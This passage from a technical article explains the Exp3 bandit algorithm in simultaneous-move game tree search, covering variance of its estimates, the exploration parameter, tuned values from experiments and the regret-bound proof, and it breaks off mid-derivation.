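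The two forms differ more after an extreme estimate. With gains, a high payoff from a rare action multiplies its weight and reduces the probability of every other action. If σ(a) could fall to 0.001, a payoff of 1 with η = 0.02 would multiply the weight by e²⁰, or almost 500 million. With losses, an estimate of the same size would divide that action's weight by e²⁰, and the other actions would share nearly all of its already small probability.

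This difference affects the proofs, which bound the exponential with a quadratic. For losses, e^(−z) ≤ 1 − z + z²/2 holds for every z ≥ 0. For gains, e^z ≤ 1 + z + z² holds for z up to 1 but fails for large z. The exploration term, together with η = γ/K, keeps z = ηx(a)/σ(a) at or below 1. Gilles Stoltz observed in 2005 that the loss form needs no separate exploration term to achieve low regret on average.

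Exp3 can have low regret on average and still do very badly in a single run. Suppose a player uses the loss form to choose between two actions over 10,000 rounds, with no exploration term and the standard learning rate of about 0.0083. In the first half, A loses nothing and B loses 0.29 every round. In the second half, A loses 1 every round and B loses nothing. If B's probability falls to 1 in 80,000 during the first half, there is a 5% chance that the player draws B once more over the next 4,000 rounds. That draw would raise B's estimated loss by 0.29 · 80,000 = 23,200. A's estimated loss rises by only about 5,000 in the second half, so the player would stay with A and lose about 3,550 more than if it had always played B.

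Such failures persist in longer runs. For a suitable loss between ¼ and ½, the probability that the regret over T rounds exceeds T/4 stays above roughly 1 in 65. Lattimore (2019) proves that with standard importance-weighted estimates, a large class of related algorithms can have a regret whose variance grows like T², the worst possible rate for bounded losses. According to MIT's *Topics in Multiagent Learning* (2024), the variance of the estimates also makes it hard to prove high-probability regret bounds for Exp3.

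### Exp3-IX: a deliberately low estimate

A small bias can remove most of this variance. Neu (2015), in *Explore no more*, analyses Exp3-IX, a loss-based version with no uniform exploration that adds a positive constant to the denominator:

ℓ̃(a) = ℓ(a)/(σ(a) + ξ) if the player draws a, and 0 otherwise.

(Neu writes γ for this constant, renamed ξ here to avoid confusion with the exploration parameter.) The estimate's expected value is σ(a)ℓ(a)/(σ(a) + ξ), which is below the true loss. Its variance is ℓ(a)²σ(a)(1 − σ(a))/(σ(a) + ξ)². Since (σ(a) + ξ)² is at least 4σ(a)ξ, the variance cannot exceed 1/(4ξ), however rarely the action is chosen.

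For an action with a true loss of 0.5 and ξ = 0.005, the two loss estimates compare as follows:

| σ(a) | Mean, unbiased | Variance, unbiased | Mean, Exp3-IX | Variance, Exp3-IX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.495 | 0.245 |
| 0.02 | 0.5 | 12.25 | 0.4 | 7.84 |
| 0.001 | 0.5 | 250 | 0.083 | 6.9 |

The bias is negligible for common actions but large for rare ones, which look better than they are. The player therefore chooses rare actions more often than it would with unbiased estimates. IX stands for "implicit exploration", which *Bandits on graphs and structures* (2026) describes as "merely pretending to explore". Ordinary exploration changes the player's action probabilities, whereas Exp3-IX changes the loss estimates. Neu credits the idea to earlier joint work with Kocák, Valko and Munos on problems in which the player also sees the losses of some actions it did not choose.

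Neu recommends ξ = η/2, which is about 0.0042 in the example with 10,000 rounds. The unlucky draw of B then adds about 70 to B's estimated loss instead of 23,200, and the player can still switch to B in the second half.

Neu also proves that, with probability at least 1 − δ, no action's total estimated loss exceeds its true total by more than ln(K/δ)/(2ξ). The proof first shows that ℓ̃(a) is at most ln(1 + 2ξℓ(a)/σ(a))/(2ξ). Multiplying by 2ξ and taking the exponential cancels the logarithm, so the expected value of exp(2ξℓ̃(a)) is at most 1 + 2ξℓ(a), which is at most exp(2ξℓ(a)). Large overshoots are therefore exponentially rare. With five actions and a million rounds, the recommended ξ is about 0.0004, and the overshoot stays below about 7,750, or 0.8% of the number of rounds, with 99% probability.

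For gains, the corresponding correction must raise the estimates. Exp3.P, a variant by Auer and colleagues, keeps the uniform exploration and adds β/σ(a) to every action's estimate in every round, where β is a small constant. The search programs that Bošanský and colleagues tested use neither correction, only the plain gain estimate with exploration.

### Why payoffs must lie between 0 and 1

The limit ηx(a)/σ(a) ≤ 1 also requires payoffs of at most 1. Suppose a program used the raw payoffs in the lopsided Rock, Paper, Scissors, with γ = 0.1. If player 1 won 50 with rock in the first round, rock's weight would become e⁵ ≈ 148 and its probability would rise from 0.333 to 0.921. With the rescaled payoff of 1, the probability rises only to 0.354.

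Rescaling changes how fast Exp3 learns but not the equilibrium strategies. Dividing every payoff by 100 has the same effect as dividing the learning rate by 100. The range must also cover extreme results that sensible play never produces, which helps explain why Exp3 learned more slowly when the Goofspiel programs played for points.

In Bošanský and colleagues' version of the 13-card game, the prize cards are worth 0 to 12 points, or 78 in total, so the final margin lies between −78 and 78. A two-point advantage for one action over another is therefore only 2/156 = 0.013 after rescaling. Over the roughly 8,000 visits that Exp3 makes to the root per move, this adds about 103 to the difference between the two actions' totals. If each card has probability 1/13 and earns about ½, the standard deviation of a single total is about 155, so the advantage is smaller than the noise.

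The noise stays large because rescaling also shifts the payoffs, so an even result (a margin of 0) becomes ½. A wider range shrinks the differences between actions but leaves most payoffs close to ½. Since the variance depends on the square of the payoff, the noise hardly changes.

Regret matching avoids this problem because multiplying every regret by the same number leaves its probabilities unchanged. UCT can compensate for a wide range with a larger constant C, although different nodes may need different constants. With Exp3, a single range for the whole game is especially unhelpful near the end. When only the prizes worth 1 and 2 remain in Goofspiel, the margin can change by at most three points in either direction, so the possible final margins cover less than 4% of the range.

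### Dividing by one probability or by the whole path

In SM-MCTS with Exp3, a simulation samples actions at every node it passes through, but each node divides the result u only by the probability of the action sampled at that node. If player 1's root action was sampled with probability 0.2, the root adds u/0.2 = 5u to that action's total, however unlikely the later moves were.

Online outcome sampling takes those later moves into account. Lanctot, Lisý and Winands (2014), in *Monte Carlo Tree Search in Simultaneous Move Games with Applications to Goofspiel*, introduced it as a search version of counterfactual regret minimisation, a method best known from poker. Bošanský and colleagues use a simpler variant with less variance. In each iteration, it updates the regrets of one player, and only that player makes exploratory moves. At every node on the path, it multiplies the result by

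(probability of the player's later moves under its current strategy) / (probability with which the search sampled them)

and then divides by the sampling probability of the action chosen at the node itself. The opponent's moves come straight from its current strategy, so their probabilities cancel. The weighting removes the effect of exploration: on average, the result equals what the current strategies would earn without it.

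The ratio is a product over all the player's later moves, so it can vary widely. Suppose the player has ten moves left with five actions each, its current strategy is pure at each move, and the search picks an action uniformly at random 20% of the time. The search then samples the strategy's move with probability 0.8 + 0.2/5 = 0.84 at each step. All ten moves follow the strategy with probability 0.84¹⁰ = 0.175, in which case the payoff is multiplied by 1/0.175 = 5.7. Otherwise the ratio is 0 and the update adds nothing. For a payoff u, the variance is u²(1/0.175 − 1) = 4.7u², even before the division at the node itself. This is the earlier variance formula with the probability of the whole path in place of σ(a).

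Wasted simulations were common in the larger games that Bošanský and colleagues tested. On a 13 × 13 Tron board, only about 1,000 of the 12,000 iterations per second changed any regret at the root. In random games with 15 rounds and five actions per player, about 3,000 of the 20,000 iterations per second did.

They also measured the variance of the regret updates at the root, taking the largest update among the actions in each iteration. They compared online outcome sampling with SM-MCTS using regret matching, in three runs per game:

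| Game | Online outcome sampling | Regret matching |
|---|---|---|
| Goofspiel, 13 cards | 26,738 to 32,940 | 283 to 552 |
| Oshi-Zumo, 50 coins | 1,011 to 1,226 | 7.9 to 9.2 |
| Tron, 13 × 13 board | 22 to 40 | 0.75 to 0.84 |

In the first Goofspiel run, the variance was about 33,000 for online outcome sampling and 283 for regret matching, with roughly 12,000 iterations each. Averaging over that many independent updates gives standard errors of about 1.6 and 0.15 points, respectively. In five-card Goofspiel, online outcome sampling had a variance of about 350 and ran some 200,000 iterations a second, so noise was much less of a problem.

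The lower figures are for regret matching, so they do not show how noisy Exp3 is. Regret matching fills in the payoffs of unchosen actions from stored averages and never divides by σ(a), even at the node itself. Exp3 divides by σ(a), and its shifted payoffs add more noise. With 13 equally likely cards and payoffs near ½, the variance of one Exp3 estimate is 0.25 · 12 = 3. On the original points scale, which runs from −78 to 78, this variance is about 73,000, more than the figure for online outcome sampling. The measurements still support avoiding whole-path weights, and because Exp3 weights only one step, its variance does not also multiply with the depth of the tree.

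Kovařík and Lisý also advise against whole-path weighting in games simple enough to do without it, because its high variance slows learning. With one-step weighting, however, the value being estimated changes during the search. At each iteration, Exp3's estimate is unbiased for the result that an action would produce under the current behavior of the rules below the node, including their exploratory moves. In the small tree from the first section, the bottom-right entry leads to Matching Pennies and should be worth ½. If the two copies of Exp3 there currently show heads with probabilities 0.6 and 0.7, the root receives 0.6 · 0.7 + 0.4 · 0.3 = 0.54 on average. After they adjust, it may receive 0.47. The root's totals give old and new results equal weight, and Kovařík and Lisý show that with some low-regret rules such shifts can lead the search away from equilibrium.

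Play below a node also changes during online outcome sampling, but the theory of counterfactual regret minimisation shows that low regret at every node still gives low regret in the whole game. Bošanský and colleagues use this to prove that online outcome sampling comes as close to equilibrium as desired, with high probability, if it runs long enough. The number of iterations in their bound is inversely proportional to the square of the smallest probability of sampling any single ending of the game, so it grows very quickly with depth.

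## What the exploration parameter does

Exp3 has only one setting, γ, which controls both how much the player explores and how fast it learns, so increasing one also increases the other. The best value depends on the game, the number of actions and the time available.

### A floor under every probability

The γ/K term keeps each action's probability at or above γ/K. The two copies of Exp3 draw independently, so if the players have K₁ and K₂ actions, every joint action has a probability of at least γ²/(K₁K₂) in every round. Each joint action therefore keeps being played however long the run lasts, which rules out the deadlock in which two copies of UCT never try (a, B) or (b, A). In a tree, the search also keeps returning to every position. Kovařík and Lisý call this property guaranteed exploration, and their convergence theorems require it.

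The floor on how often a joint action is played can be very low. In the lopsided Rock, Paper, Scissors with γ = 0.1, a joint action that neither player favors may come up only once in 900 rounds on average. With the 50 actions of Oshi-Zumo and the same γ, the average gap can reach 250,000 rounds, and Exp3 had time for only about 2,500 rounds per move. Raising γ to 0.8 shortens the average gap to at most about 3,900 rounds.

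The floor also limits the noise in the payoff estimates, because it caps the importance weight at K/γ. With three actions, the cap is 30 when γ = 0.1 and 300 when γ = 0.01.

### Why the learning rate depends on γ

The regret proof for the gain form requires that no payoff add more than 1 to an exponent, and setting η = γ/K ensures this. If a program sets η separately, a payoff can add as much as ηK/γ, so the proof holds only if η is at most γ/K.

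Suppose a programmer with five actions lowers γ from 0.1 to 0.01 to reduce exploration but leaves η at 0.02. The largest step is now 10. If one action's weight has fallen to 1/22,000 of the leader's and the other three actions have negligible weights, a single payoff of 1 raises that action's probability from 0.002 to about 0.44. If η had fallen to 0.002 along with γ, the action would have needed at least ten such payoffs to catch up.

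Setting η below γ/K is safe, but the player learns more slowly from the same amount of exploration. With γ = 0.1 and five actions, the standard η is 0.02, and if one action earns 0.1 more per round than another, its relative weight grows by a factor of e about every 500 rounds. With η = 0.002, this takes 5,000 rounds.

### What happens when γ is 0

In the standard form, γ = 0 also makes η = 0. Every exponential is then 1, so the player always chooses uniformly at random, whatever the payoffs. Setting γ = 1 has the same effect, because exploration then takes up all of the probability. With a very small γ, Exp3 plays almost uniformly for a long time, so reducing γ does not always make it greedier.

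A program could instead drop exploration and keep η positive. If payoffs are expressed as gains, the player may then settle permanently on a bad action. Suppose there are two actions, A and B, η is 0.05, and A did so well early on that its weight is now e⁵ ≈ 148 times B's. From now on, A earns 0.5 every round and B would earn 1. The player draws B in the next round with probability 1/149. If it draws A, A's total rises by about 0.5, which cuts the odds of drawing B by about 2.5%. As long as the player keeps drawing A, the probabilities of drawing B in each round shrink geometrically and add up to about 0.27. The chance that the player never tries B again is therefore about e^(−0.27), or 76%.

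With γ = 0.1, the learning rate is still 0.05, but the player draws B at least once every 20 rounds on average. B's total then grows twice as fast as A's, and B catches up after about 200 rounds on average. The loss form can recover even without exploration, because the player loses 0.5 each time they choose A. A's weight falls and B's probability rises until the player tries B.

### Speed against noise

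If one action earns Δ more per round than another, its lead in the exponent grows by γΔ/K per round on average. Its weight relative to the other's therefore increases by a factor of e every K/(γΔ) rounds. With three actions and Δ = 0.1, this takes 60 rounds when γ = 0.5, 300 when γ = 0.1 and 30,000 when γ = 0.001.

A smaller γ does not make up for its slowness with greater reliability. For an action at the floor with payoff x, the variance of one estimate is about x²K/γ. Multiplying by η² gives a variance of about x²γ/K per round in the exponent, so the standard deviation after t rounds is about x√(γt/K). The ratio of the lead to this noise is

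(Δ/x) · √(γt/K).

The player's confidence in identifying the better action depends on the exploration parameter γ and the number of rounds t only through their product. If γ is ten times smaller, the player needs ten times as many rounds to reach the same confidence.

A large γ adds permanent noise to the strategy. The equilibrium of the lopsided Rock, Paper, Scissors plays rock with probability 1/16. When γ exceeds 3/16, the floor on each action's probability is above 1/16, so Exp3 cannot play the equilibrium strategy in any round. Bošanský and colleagues compared five values of γ from 0.001 to 0.5 in this game and found that less exploration led to a less exploitable strategy.

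Kovařík and Lisý found that a small γ was a disadvantage in a game they call Anti, where ending the game looks attractive at each stage but continuing to the last stage is best. With little exploration, the search took longer to find that continuing was better, and by then the wrong action had built up a larger total.

### Constant, tuned and decreasing γ

With a constant γ, the player explores in the same share of rounds no matter how long it runs, so its average regret need not fall to zero. In a tree, the noise from exploration also builds up with depth.

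If the number of rounds T is known in advance, the programmer can choose γ to suit it. Auer and colleagues use

γ = √(K ln K / ((e − 1)T)),

or 1 if the formula gives more than 1. With three actions, this is 0.014 for 10,000 rounds and 0.0014 for a million. In a tree search, however, T is hard to know. The program often has a time limit instead of a fixed number of iterations, and positions deep in the tree receive far fewer visits than the root.

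A decreasing γ needs no forecast, because each node can use its own visit count t. Kovařík and Lisý analyse a version in which the player explores with probability 1/√t and otherwise follows some underlying algorithm. They prove that this adds nothing to the algorithm's long-run average regret, whereas exploring with a constant probability γ can add up to γ. The approximate numbers of exploratory rounds with three actions show why:

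| Schedule | In 10,000 rounds | In 1,000,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Constant, γ = 0.1 | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| Tuned to the number of rounds | 140 | 1,400 |
| Decreasing, γ = 1/√t | 200 | 2,000 |

With the decreasing schedule, exploration takes up 2% of the shorter run and 0.2% of the longer one.

The exploration probability γ must not decrease much faster than 1/√t. If both players explore with probability 1/√t, they explore in the same round with probability 1/t. The sum of these probabilities is infinite but grows slowly, reaching only about 14 joint explorations on average after a million rounds. With γ = 1/t^0.6, the players would explore together only about six times on average in an endless run, so the search might never try some joint actions.

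In Exp3 itself, a decreasing γ also lowers the learning rate. With γ = 1/√t, a steady advantage of Δ per round contributes Δ√t/K to the exponent, and this still grows with t. With γ = 1/t, the contribution would stay at Δ/K, so the player would never strongly favor the better action.

Another method keeps γ constant within blocks of rounds. Kovařík and Lisý describe running an algorithm whose long-run average regret is at most 1, then switching to one with a bound of ½, then ⅓, and so on. If the blocks get longer quickly enough, the later ones dominate the average regret, which tends to zero.

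### Removing exploration from the answer

A search explores to gather information, but the strategy it reports does not have to explore. *Upper Confidence Trees with Short Term Partial Information* (Teytaud and Flory, 2011), which applies tree search to the card game Urban Rivals, suggests removing the exploration before using the result. To do this, the program subtracts γ/K from each probability in the average strategy, replaces any negative result with 0 and rescales the rest so that they add up to 1.

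For example, suppose three actions have average probabilities (0.40, 0.35, 0.25) and γ = 0.3. Subtracting 0.1 from each leaves (0.30, 0.25, 0.15), which adds up to 0.70. Dividing by 0.70 gives about (0.43, 0.36, 0.21).

With a constant γ, this recovers the exact average of the exponential part of the strategy, because every round's probabilities contain the same γ/K. With a decreasing γ, the program would have to subtract the average of γ/K over the run instead. Replacing negative results with 0 matters mainly if the program uses visit counts, since an action's share of the visits can fall below γ/K by chance.

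Removing exploration corrects only the player's own reported strategy. As Kovařík and Lisý point out, the player still learned against an opponent who was exploring, and from payoffs that exploratory moves further down the tree had distorted.

The paper's Proposition 6.2 shows that in a matrix game with payoffs between 0 and 1, each player's exploitability in the long run is at most 2γ before removal and at most γ after it. With γ = 0.1, these bounds are 0.2 and 0.1.

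The proposition covers a variant in which each player explores with probability γ and otherwise follows an algorithm whose average regret tends to zero. That algorithm ignores the results of the exploratory rounds. Standard Exp3 uses them, so the proposition does not apply to it. In a short search, Exp3 can hardly do without these results, since with γ = 0.8 the variant would discard four out of five simulations.

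Removing the exploration does not always help, despite the two limits. Suppose both players use the variant in the lopsided Rock, Paper, Scissors with γ = 0.1. Each underlying algorithm learns to respond to everything the opponent does, including its exploration. The equilibrium gives every action a probability above γ/K = 0.033, so the underlying algorithms can compensate for the exploration. The average strategies, with exploration included, converge to the exact equilibrium, (1/16, 10/16, 5/16). Removing the exploration changes them to about (0.032, 0.657, 0.310), which loses 1.7 points a round to an opponent who always plays scissors.

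Exploration removal works best when the equilibrium gives some actions zero probability. In the two-by-two game where the UCT players' choices became synchronized, a player with γ = 0.2 who has learned that action a is better will still play action b with probability 0.1, and removal eliminates this mistake. Positions where the equilibrium excludes some actions far outnumber the others in five-card Goofspiel and the small Oshi-Zumo game.

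Kovařík and Lisý measured a large benefit from removal in a tree search with Exp3 and γ = 0.2, and recommend it in all cases. In games with a pure equilibrium, their search with removal often found the exact solution even when γ was 0.4. Where the equilibrium required unequal mixing, the remaining exploitability seemed to grow in proportion to γ. Removal is therefore a sensible default, though the Rock, Paper, Scissors example shows that it can do harm.

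### Tuned values

Bošanský and colleagues tuned γ separately for each game by playing each candidate value against the same five opponents and choosing the value with the highest average win rate. The opponents were a backward-induction program with a heuristic evaluation function and four sampling programs, one of which used Exp3 with γ = 0.2. In some experiments, the sampling programs scored positions with an evaluation function instead of random rollouts. The table shows the chosen values for Exp3 and for regret matching, which also explores uniformly with probability γ. The learning rates follow from the number of actions at the start of the game.

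| Game | Actions per player | γ for Exp3 | η = γ/K | γ for regret matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goofspiel, 13 cards, random prize order | 13 | 0.3 | 0.023 | 0.1 |
| Goofspiel, 13 cards, known prize order | 13 | 0.2 | 0.015 | 0.1 |
| Oshi-Zumo, 50 coins, rollouts | 50 | 0.8 | 0.016 | 0.1 |
| Oshi-Zumo, 50 coins, evaluation function | 50 | 0.8 | 0.016 | 0.1 |
| Random games, 15 rounds | 5 | 0.6 | 0.12 | 0.3 |
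| Tron, 13 × 13 board, rollouts | at most 4 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.1 |
| Tron, 13 × 13 board, evaluation function | at most 4 | 0.1 | 0.025 | 0.2 |

In the pursuit game, the best value even depended on the side: 0.5 for the pursuer and 0.2 for the evader.

Bošanský and colleagues call the value of 0.8 for Oshi-Zumo surprising, since it makes four out of five choices random. The link between γ and η probably explains much of this high value. With 50 actions, even γ = 0.8 gives a learning rate of only 0.016, one of the lowest in the table. Over 2,500 visits, an advantage of 0.1 per round multiplies an action's relative weight by e⁴ ≈ 55 on average. With γ = 0.1, the factor would be only e^0.5 ≈ 1.6, so the search would end before Exp3 had learned much. In regret matching, γ does not affect the learning speed, and its best values were between 0.1 and 0.3.

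The tuned values are also well above those from the formula of Auer and colleagues. The formula gives 0.05 for the roughly 8,000 visits to the root in Goofspiel with a random prize order, and 0.21 for 2,500 visits in Oshi-Zumo. One likely reason is that the formula is designed to limit losses from poor payoffs throughout the run. In a search, the simulated payoffs do not matter in themselves, and the program removes the exploration from its answer. Most nodes also receive far fewer visits than the root, which favors a larger γ.

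The choice of γ matters more in some games than in others. In Goofspiel with a random prize order, the average win rate was 52.3% with γ = 0.3 and between 50.3% and 51.9% with the other values from 0.1 to 0.5. Each average has a margin of error of about 1.3 points, so the results do not clearly show that 0.3 is better than nearby values. In Oshi-Zumo with an evaluation function, the average rose from 46.0% with γ = 0.4 to 54.8% with γ = 0.8, then fell to 52.3% with γ = 0.9.

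The best value also depends on the opponent. In Goofspiel, Exp3 did best against the backward-induction program with γ = 0.5, the highest value tested, and best against online outcome sampling with γ = 0.2. In *Monte Carlo Tree Search Variants for Simultaneous Move Games* (2014), Tak, Winands and Lanctot had earlier compared Exp3, regret matching and two forms of UCT across nine games. They also found that the methods' ranking depended strongly on the game and the opponent, and they warned that tuning is not straightforward. The differences between parameter settings shrank when Bošanský and colleagues allowed five seconds per move instead of one.

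## The regret bound and Hannan consistency

A player who uses Exp3 earns almost as much as the best single action would have earned, whatever the opponent does. The best-known version of this guarantee concerns expected payoffs, but self-play requires a stronger version that holds for individual runs.

### Regret

Suppose the player has played T rounds. Let xₜ(a) be the payoff that action a would have earned in round t against the opponent's actual move, and let uₜ be the payoff the player received. Action a would have earned G(a) = Σₜ xₜ(a) in total. The largest of these totals is G_max, and the player's own total is G = Σₜ uₜ. The regret is

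R = G_max − G,

and the average regret is R/T.

In the two rounds of the lopsided Rock, Paper, Scissors described earlier, player 1 chose paper and then rock, while player 2 chose rock and then scissors. Player 1 earned 0.75 + 1 = 1.75. Against the same moves, playing rock twice would have earned 1.5, paper twice 1.2 and scissors twice 0.5, so player 1's regret is 1.5 − 1.75 = −0.25. Regret can be negative because it compares a player who may switch actions with the best single action played in every round. Player 2 earned 0.25 and would have earned 1.25 by playing paper twice, so player 2's regret is 1.

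Regret compares a player's earnings with those of the best fixed action, which is a modest benchmark. If an opponent cycles through rock, paper and scissors in the plain version of the game, playing any one action throughout earns an average of ½ per round. A player who averages ½ therefore has no regret, even though one who spotted the pattern would win every round.

A selection rule is ε-Hannan consistent if, against any opponent, the lim sup of its average regret R/T as T grows is at most ε with probability 1, where the probability is over the player's own random draws. The average regret may exceed ε early on, but it cannot keep returning to any fixed level above ε. If ε = 0, the rule is called Hannan consistent. Since payoffs lie between 0 and 1, every rule is 1-Hannan consistent.

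### From Hannan to the bandit problem

Hannan consistency is named after the statistician James Hannan, who published the first rule of this kind in 1957. Gilliland and Ramamoorthi explain in *A Conversation with James Hannan* (2010) that the rule plays a best response to a smoothed record of the opponent's past moves. They suggest that the cryptic style and notation of Hannan's paper kept its results from becoming widely known. Researchers in online learning rediscovered the work in the 1990s, and the term "Hannan consistency" may have first appeared in a 2001 paper by Hart and Mas-Colell.

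Hannan's player knows the payoff matrix and sees every move the opponent makes. *Repetitive Play of an Unknown Game Against Nature* (Subert, 1967) dropped both assumptions. Subert's player knows only its own actions and sees only its own losses. It occasionally makes a test move at random, less and less often over time, and otherwise plays the action that has done best in the tests. The opponent, "Nature", fixes all its moves in advance. In 1968, Alfredo Baños solved the harder problem in which the opponent may react to the player's moves. According to *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi, 2012), this is exactly the bandit problem with a reacting opponent, which computer scientists later rediscovered. Exp3 added a simple rule with an explicit regret bound for any number of rounds.

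### The proof, step by step

Auer and colleagues prove the regret bound by tracking the sum of Exp3's weights. The player's total reward limits how large this sum can grow, and the estimated total reward of any single action sets a minimum for it. Comparing these upper and lower limits gives the bound.

**Step 1: the growth in one round.** Let w(a) = exp(ηX̂ₐ) be the weight of action a at the start of round t, and let W(t) be the sum of the weights, so W(1) = K. The update multiplies each weight by exp(ηx̂ₜ(a)), where x̂ₜ(a) is the importance-weighted estimate. Therefore

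W(t+1)/W(t) = Σₐ (w(a)/W(t)) · exp(ηx̂ₜ(a)).

Rearranging the selection formula gives w(a)/W(t) = (σₜ(a) − γ/K)/(1 − γ).

**Step 2: replacing the exponential.** For every z ≤ 1,

e^z ≤ 1 + z + (e − 2)z².

This holds because (e^z − 1 − z)/z² increases with z and equals e − 2 at z = 1. It applies here because an estimate is at most K/γ and η = γ/K, so ηx̂ₜ(a) is at most 1. Substituting it, and dropping −γ/K from the second and third terms, gives

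W(t+1)/W(t) ≤ 1 + η/(1 − γ) · Σₐ σₜ(a)x̂ₜ(a) + (e − 2)η²/(1 − γ) · Σₐ σₜ(a)x̂ₜ(a)².

Only the chosen action has a nonzero estimate, uₜ/σₜ(a), so the first sum is uₜ. The second sum is uₜ times that estimate. Since uₜ ≤ 1, the second sum is at most Σₐ x̂ₜ(a).

**Step 3: summing the logarithms.** Since ln(1 + z) ≤ z, the logarithm of each ratio is at most the sum of its last two terms. Adding the logarithms over all T rounds cancels every W except the first and last:

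ln(W(T+1)/K) ≤ η/(1 − γ) · G + (e − 2)η²/(1 − γ) · Σₐ X̂ₐ.

**Step 4: a lower limit.** The sum of the weights is at least as large as the weight of any one action j, so

ln(W(T+1)/K) ≥ ηX̂ⱼ − ln K.

Combining this with step 3 and multiplying by (1 − γ)/η gives

G ≥ (1 − γ)X̂ⱼ − (K ln K)/γ − (e − 2)(γ/K) · Σₐ X̂ₐ.

The argument has not used probability so far, so this inequality holds in every run, however lucky or unlucky the draws.

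**Step 5: taking expectations.** Suppose the opponent fixes its moves in advance. Every G(a) is then a fixed number, and the expected value of X̂ₐ is G(a) because the estimates are unbiased. Let j be the best action, so G(j) = G_max. The K totals add up to at most K · G_max, and therefore

E[G] ≥ (1 − γ)G_max − (K ln K)/γ − (e − 2)γG_max.

Rearranging gives the theorem:

G_max − E[G] ≤ (e − 1)γG_max + (K ln K)/γ.

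### Tuning γ

The first term of the bound grows with γ and the second shrinks. G_max is at most T, and the sum (e − 1)γT + (K ln K)/γ is smallest when the two terms are equal. This happens at γ = √(K ln K/((e − 1)T)), the formula given earlier. The bound is then 2√(e − 1) · √(TK ln K), which Auer and colleagues round up to

2.63 √(TK ln K).

For three actions and a million rounds, K ln K is 3.30 and the best γ is about 0.0014. The table shows the effect of other choices:

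| γ | (e − 1)γT | (K ln K)/γ | Average regret, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 172,000 | 33 | 0.172 |
| 0.01 | 17,200 | 330 | 0.018 |
| 0.0014 | 2,400 | 2,400 | 0.005 |
| 0.0001 | 170 | 33,000 | 0.033 |

With the tuned γ, the expected regret over a million rounds is at most about 4,800, or 0.005 a round. In the lopsided Rock, Paper, Scissors, whose original payoffs span 100 points, this is about half a point a round. Over 10,000 rounds, the tuned bound is 0.048 a round, so playing 100 times as many rounds reduces the bound per round by a factor of ten.

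If the programmer knows that no action can earn more than some total g below T, they can use g in place of T in the formula. For example, if the best action wins at most a tenth of the million rounds, γ rises to 0.0044 and the bound falls to about 1,500.

The loss form has a better constant. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi prove a bound of √(2TK ln K) for Exp3 with losses and no separate exploration, or about 2,600 in this example. If the player does not know T and lowers the learning rate over time, the bound is 2√(TK ln K), or about 3,600.

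### How close this is to the best possible

No rule can do much better against every opponent. Auer and colleagues prove that for any K ≥ 2 and any T, some way of assigning payoffs makes the expected regret at least

(1/20) · √(KT),

provided T is at least K. The payoffs that prove this need no clever adversary. Every action is a fair coin that pays 0 or 1, except for one randomly chosen action that wins slightly more often, by a margin of order √(K/T).

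With three actions and a million rounds, √(K/T) is 0.0017, so the good action wins about 50.17% of the time. Distinguishing it from an action that wins half the time takes on the order of 1/0.0017², or about 330,000 plays. Playing each of the three actions that many times takes about a million rounds, so by the time the player can identify the good action, few rounds are left to benefit from it.

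In this example, the lower bound is about 87, far below 4,800, but most of that gap comes from the constants. The growth rates differ by a factor of √(ln K), which is 1.05 for three actions and 2.0 for 50. Jean-Yves Audibert and Sébastien Bubeck removed this factor in 2009 with a family of rules that replace the exponential with a power function. Some of these rules achieve a bound of order √(KT). Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi note that this result concerns a weak form of expected regret. Audibert and Bubeck conjectured that no rule can remove the logarithm from the bound on the strong form when the opponent reacts.

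### What the expectation hides

Step 5 assumes that the opponent fixed its moves in advance. In self-play, the opponent is another copy of Exp3, and its later choices depend on the payoffs from the player's earlier draws. The totals G(a) are therefore random too, and the best action in hindsight may differ from run to run.

The proof still bounds E[G(a) − G] for each fixed action a, and therefore also the largest of these K expectations, which Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi call the pseudo-regret. The expected regret is E[G_max − G], where the best action can differ from run to run. It is never smaller than the pseudo-regret and can be much larger.

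Consider a game in which player 1 has two actions, A and B, and player 2 has three columns:

| | column 1 | column 2 | column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | ½ | 1 | 0 |
| **B** | ½ | 0 | 1 |

Player 1 tosses a fair coin in every round to choose between A and B. Player 2 plays column 1 in the first round and sees player 1's action. If that action was A, player 2 plays column 2 in every later round, and if it was B, player 2 plays column 3.

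Over 1,000 rounds, player 1 earns 500 on average. In half the runs, action A would have earned 999.5 and action B 0.5, and in the other half the reverse. Averaged over all runs, each action would have earned 500, so the pseudo-regret is 0. But in every run the better action would have earned 999.5, so the expected regret is 499.5.

Exp3 would soon find the winning action in this game. The example shows only that a bound on pseudo-regret does not by itself rule out such failures. The equilibrium result for self-play requires low regret against the action that would have done best in the actual run.

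### Constant γ in the long run

The inequality from step 4 holds in every run, so with a constant γ it can be used to bound the regret of individual runs, which a bound on expected regret does not do. The proof then only needs to show that each estimated total X̂ₐ stays close to the true total G(a).

The error in round t is x̂ₜ(a) − xₜ(a). Given the earlier rounds and the opponent's current move, its expected value is zero, because the player's draw is independent of that move. The running sum of the errors is therefore a martingale. Each error is at most K/γ in size and γ is constant, so by the law of large numbers for martingales with bounded steps, the sum divided by T tends to 0 with probability 1. This holds however the opponent reacts to earlier rounds, as long as it moves without seeing the player's current draw.

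Dividing the inequality from step 4 by T therefore allows G(a)/T to replace X̂ₐ/T for every action, with an error that vanishes. The term (K ln K)/(γT) vanishes as well. Since there are only K actions, j can be the best action in hindsight, even if that action changes as the run goes on. What remains is

lim sup R/T ≤ γ + (e − 2)γ = (e − 1)γ

with probability 1. Exp3 with constant γ is thus (e − 1)γ-Hannan consistent, or 0.172-Hannan consistent when γ = 0.1. With three actions and this γ, the variance of a single error is at most 30. After a million rounds, the average error has a standard deviation of at most 0.0055.

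Kovařík and Lisý state a smaller figure. They write that the amount of exploration γ "directly translates to γ-Hannan consistency", and they refer to a textbook proof for closely related variants. Their figure is correct for the standard form too, because the extra factor e − 1 comes from a simplification in step 2. The proof dropped −γ/K there to keep the formula short. Keeping it in the second term subtracts

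η/(1 − γ) · (γ/K) · Σₐ x̂ₜ(a) = η²/(1 − γ) · Σₐ x̂ₜ(a)

from the right-hand side, since γ/K = η. This more than cancels the third term, which is at most e − 2 ≈ 0.72 times as large. The inequality from step 4 then becomes

G ≥ (1 − γ)X̂ⱼ − (K ln K)/γ,

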